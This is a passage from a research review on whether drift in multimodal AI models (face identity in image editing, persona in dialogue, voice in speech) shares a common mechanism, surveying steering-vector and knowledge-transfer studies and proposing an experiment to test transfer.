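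For a controlled comparison, the researchers used the same commercial model, source pictures and instructions to make 10,000 eight-edit sequences as grids and another 10,000 as rollouts. They then trained the same open editor on each set for 5,000 steps. By the eighth edit, the editor trained on grids scored 4.22 out of 5 for picture quality and 4.44 out of 10 for consistency with the original, compared with 3.96 and 3.84 for the editor trained on rollouts.

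The rollouts in this comparison came from another company's model, and the editor had to reproduce them, including the damage. In MT-OPSD and ACEdit, the editor starts from its own damaged pictures, but a teacher with the clean original sets the target. A flawed history can therefore be a useful starting point, even though imitating it can be harmful.

*MTEdit* is harder to explain by exposure bias. The full model was trained on 500,000 constructed sequences with teacher forcing, so it never trained on its own output. Even so, its consistency with the original after eight edits rose from 2.41 to 6.42. This could be because the editor had previously trained only on single edits, or because the new version has access to all the earlier pictures, including the first. Nobody seems to have trained the same editor both ways, on grids and on its own rollouts, so it is unclear which works better.

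Methods do transfer between media, but this is only weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because the methods apply wherever a model has to work from its own output. DAgger, for example, came from learning to drive in a racing game, which is not evidence that steering and faces drift for the same reason inside a network.

### A personality in a model that sees

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, moved learned weights from one model to another. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on dialogues that showed a high or low level of one personality trait, such as extraversion, and subtracted the original weights:

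φ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_original.

They then added this personality vector to a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text and uses the same Llama model for language. They gave the personality vector a weight of 1.4 and the vision-language model's own vector, from its training on images, a weight of 0.6, and did no further training.

The test used 200 photographs that Flickr users with extreme scores on a trait had liked. The researchers asked models with opposite personalities, "How does this scene make you feel?", and ten human judges decided which answer was more favourable. The models clearly preferred photographs that suited their assigned trait. For example, a highly extraverted model tended to like what extraverted people had liked.

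The vector worked on a new kind of input, but the output was still text, written by a language component that began as the same network. Prompts have had limited success at giving multimodal models a personality, according to *Modeling Complex Behaviors* (2026), so the result is useful in practice. However, the judges looked only at single answers, which can't show whether the personality would last through a long conversation.

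We also don't know exactly what the vector contains. If it contained only the trait, subtracting the low-extraversion vector should make a model more extraverted. But subtracting either the high or the low vector lowered the score on all five traits, and the model began to answer that an AI has no feelings. Sun and colleagues conclude that the vectors share a general ability to converse like a person. The image test partly controls for this, because both models it compares have that ability.

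### Directions shared by text and images

The evidence of transfer between kinds of output is better. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) tested three models that use the same weights to write text and draw images. To find a direction for happiness, they averaged the difference in the model's activations across 100 pairs of sentences that differed only in being happy or sad. They did the same with pairs of edited images, then added each direction to the activations while the model wrote or drew.

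Their measure, recovery, is the success rate of a direction taken from another medium divided by the success rate of a direction taken from the medium being steered. If a direction from images shifts text in the intended way 60% of the time, averaged over a range of strengths, and a direction from text does so 80% of the time, recovery is 0.75.

| Concept | From text to images | From images to text |
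|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Age | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Colour | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Size | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Left or right | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Average of all eight concepts | 1.04 | 0.68 |

Values above 1 probably occurred because the native image directions were weak in two of the models, not because the borrowed ones were unusually good. The researchers also chose a separate range of strengths for each setting, and borrowed directions needed higher strengths.

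Some of the effects are relevant to persona. A direction for formal language, found using only text, made people in the pictures wear more formal clothes. A direction for low image resolution made the model write less and express confusion. How a character speaks and how the character looks may therefore depend on some of the same parts of the network.

In the middle layers of one model, the average happy image and the average happy sentence were over ten times as far apart as the average happy and sad images. Yet the step from sad to happy pointed in a similar direction for images and sentences, with a cosine similarity of 0.47. A shared direction doesn't by itself keep a model's output consistent. The researchers applied it from outside at every step, whereas a consistent model would have to stay consistent without that intervention.

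### Knowledge that doesn't cross over

Facts transfer much less well. In *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered models' weights so that their text output would contain a new fact, for example that apples are blue, and then requested a picture without mentioning the fact. In the best case, the edit worked for 76% of the facts in text but showed in only 18.5% of the pictures. The real gap may be smaller, because an edit counted as successful in text if the model got just the next token right. Having the model write out relevant knowledge before generating the picture raised success in pictures by up to 18.6 percentage points, so the fact was often available but the image generator didn't use it.

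Training on images has an even weaker effect on text. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) taught two models to draw 600 invented people from their names alone. They changed only the language part of each network, so whatever the models learned was stored there. The models drew the right eyes, hair and accessories most of the time, but did little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions about what the people looked like.

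This is the closest thing to a negative result for the transfer of consistency. A model can learn a particular face in weights it also uses for writing and still be unable to describe the face. But keeping a character constant is more like a habit than a fact. A habit, such as giving the opening of the history more weight than recent output, might transfer even if facts don't. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) notes that studies of how knowledge flows between language and images often reach different conclusions, so neither transfer nor its absence would be very surprising.

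### Voices that drift

Speech combines the two problems because a voice has an identity, like a face, and a manner, like a persona. *Style Amnesia* (2025) tested whether spoken language models could keep to an emotion, accent, volume or speed specified at the start of a conversation. Most followed the instruction less well after their first reply.

Text-to-speech systems can also drift from the voice they are meant to reproduce. *A Comprehensive Objective Evaluation of Modern Text-to-Speech for Turkish* (2026) cut long recordings into two-second pieces and found that similarity to the reference voice declined over the recording in every system. One system, CosyVoice, kept its voice fairly stable but in one mode sounded less natural as it went on, so voice identity and sound quality can change separately, as they do in video. *MagpieTTS-LF* (2026) reports no visible drift in its system, which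 wasn't trained on long recordings. A stable voice therefore doesn't always require long training examples.

None of these studies trained a model to keep its voice steady and then checked whether its persona also became steadier. *Towards Customized Multimodal Role-Play* (2026) comes closer. Its model learns a character's personality, way of speaking and appearance from ten images and some example conversations, but it trains on all of these together, so we can't tell whether training on one improved consistency in another. No published study appears to have tested whether training for visual identity in video makes a language persona more stable, or the reverse.

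### An experiment to test it

A proper test needs a single model that writes and draws with the same weights, like those that Zeng and colleagues used. In a model with a separate image generator, training might improve only the generator, and a null result would mean little. Long series of pictures of one character could stand in for video. The experiment would go as follows:

1. Measure both kinds of drift in the untrained model. For persona, assign a character in the system prompt, hold conversations of at least 40 turns, and put the three questions from Luo and Laban to a separate copy at regular intervals. They also suggest adding up the drift over all turns, which gives one number per conversation.
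2. Train one copy on visual identity only. It draws long series from its own earlier pictures, and a teacher that has the clean opening sets the target. The characters have no described personality, and no text counts toward the loss.
3. Train a control copy on equally long series for the same number of steps, with ordinary prediction and no consistency objective.
4. Repeat the measurements on both copies with new characters.
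5. Run the reverse. Train a third copy to keep personas stable in text only, give it a control trained on equally long dialogues, and measure how well each preserves faces.

The conversations need to be ones in which the model drifts before training, because otherwise it can't improve. Creative writing would be a good choice, since *The Assistant Axis* found that models sometimes began such conversations far from the default assistant and then moved back toward it, as we would expect of a model losing an assigned role.

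All copies start from the same model, so the effect of the visual training on persona is

transfer = D_control − D_trained,

where D is persona drift after training. Suppose drift is 0.27 in the control and 0.22 in the copy trained on visual identity. Transfer is then 0.05. If direct training on personas lowers drift from 0.27 in its own control to 0.10, visual training has achieved about 29% of what direct training can.

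Transfer would support a shared mechanism if it occurred in both directions and with characters absent from training. If the control improved just as much, the likely explanation would be practice with long contexts. Transfer in only one direction would be harder to interpret. The steering results suggest that training on text would affect pictures more easily than training on pictures would affect text, but that difference could reflect how these models connect the two media more than what causes drift.

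A positive result could have two simpler explanations, and the test should check for both. Training on pictures might make the model's writing blander, and bland answers drift less, so the answers would also have to show the character's distinctive traits. Or the model might have learned to preserve the opening even when it should change. Dorfman and colleagues saw this when they also gave their image editor the original photograph. The editor preserved more of the scene but undid earlier edits, turning a yellow stool back to blue. The test should therefore include some changes the user wants, such as a new coat or a character who makes peace with an old enemy.

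If the result held up under these checks, researchers could look for the attention heads that keep attending to the opening pictures and block them, as Yu and colleagues did in video. If blocking those heads made both the face and the persona drift, and blocking other heads had no effect on either, that would be strong evidence of a shared mechanism.

A null result would count against a shared mechanism only if the pictures had clearly become more consistent and direct training on personas had worked. Even then, it would be evidence only about the habits this model had learned, not about every explanation of drift. The invented faces in the study by Aerni and colleagues show that what a model learns for drawing can be largely unavailable when it writes, even though it uses the same weights for both. Exposure bias could cause drift in both media and still need a separate fix in each.
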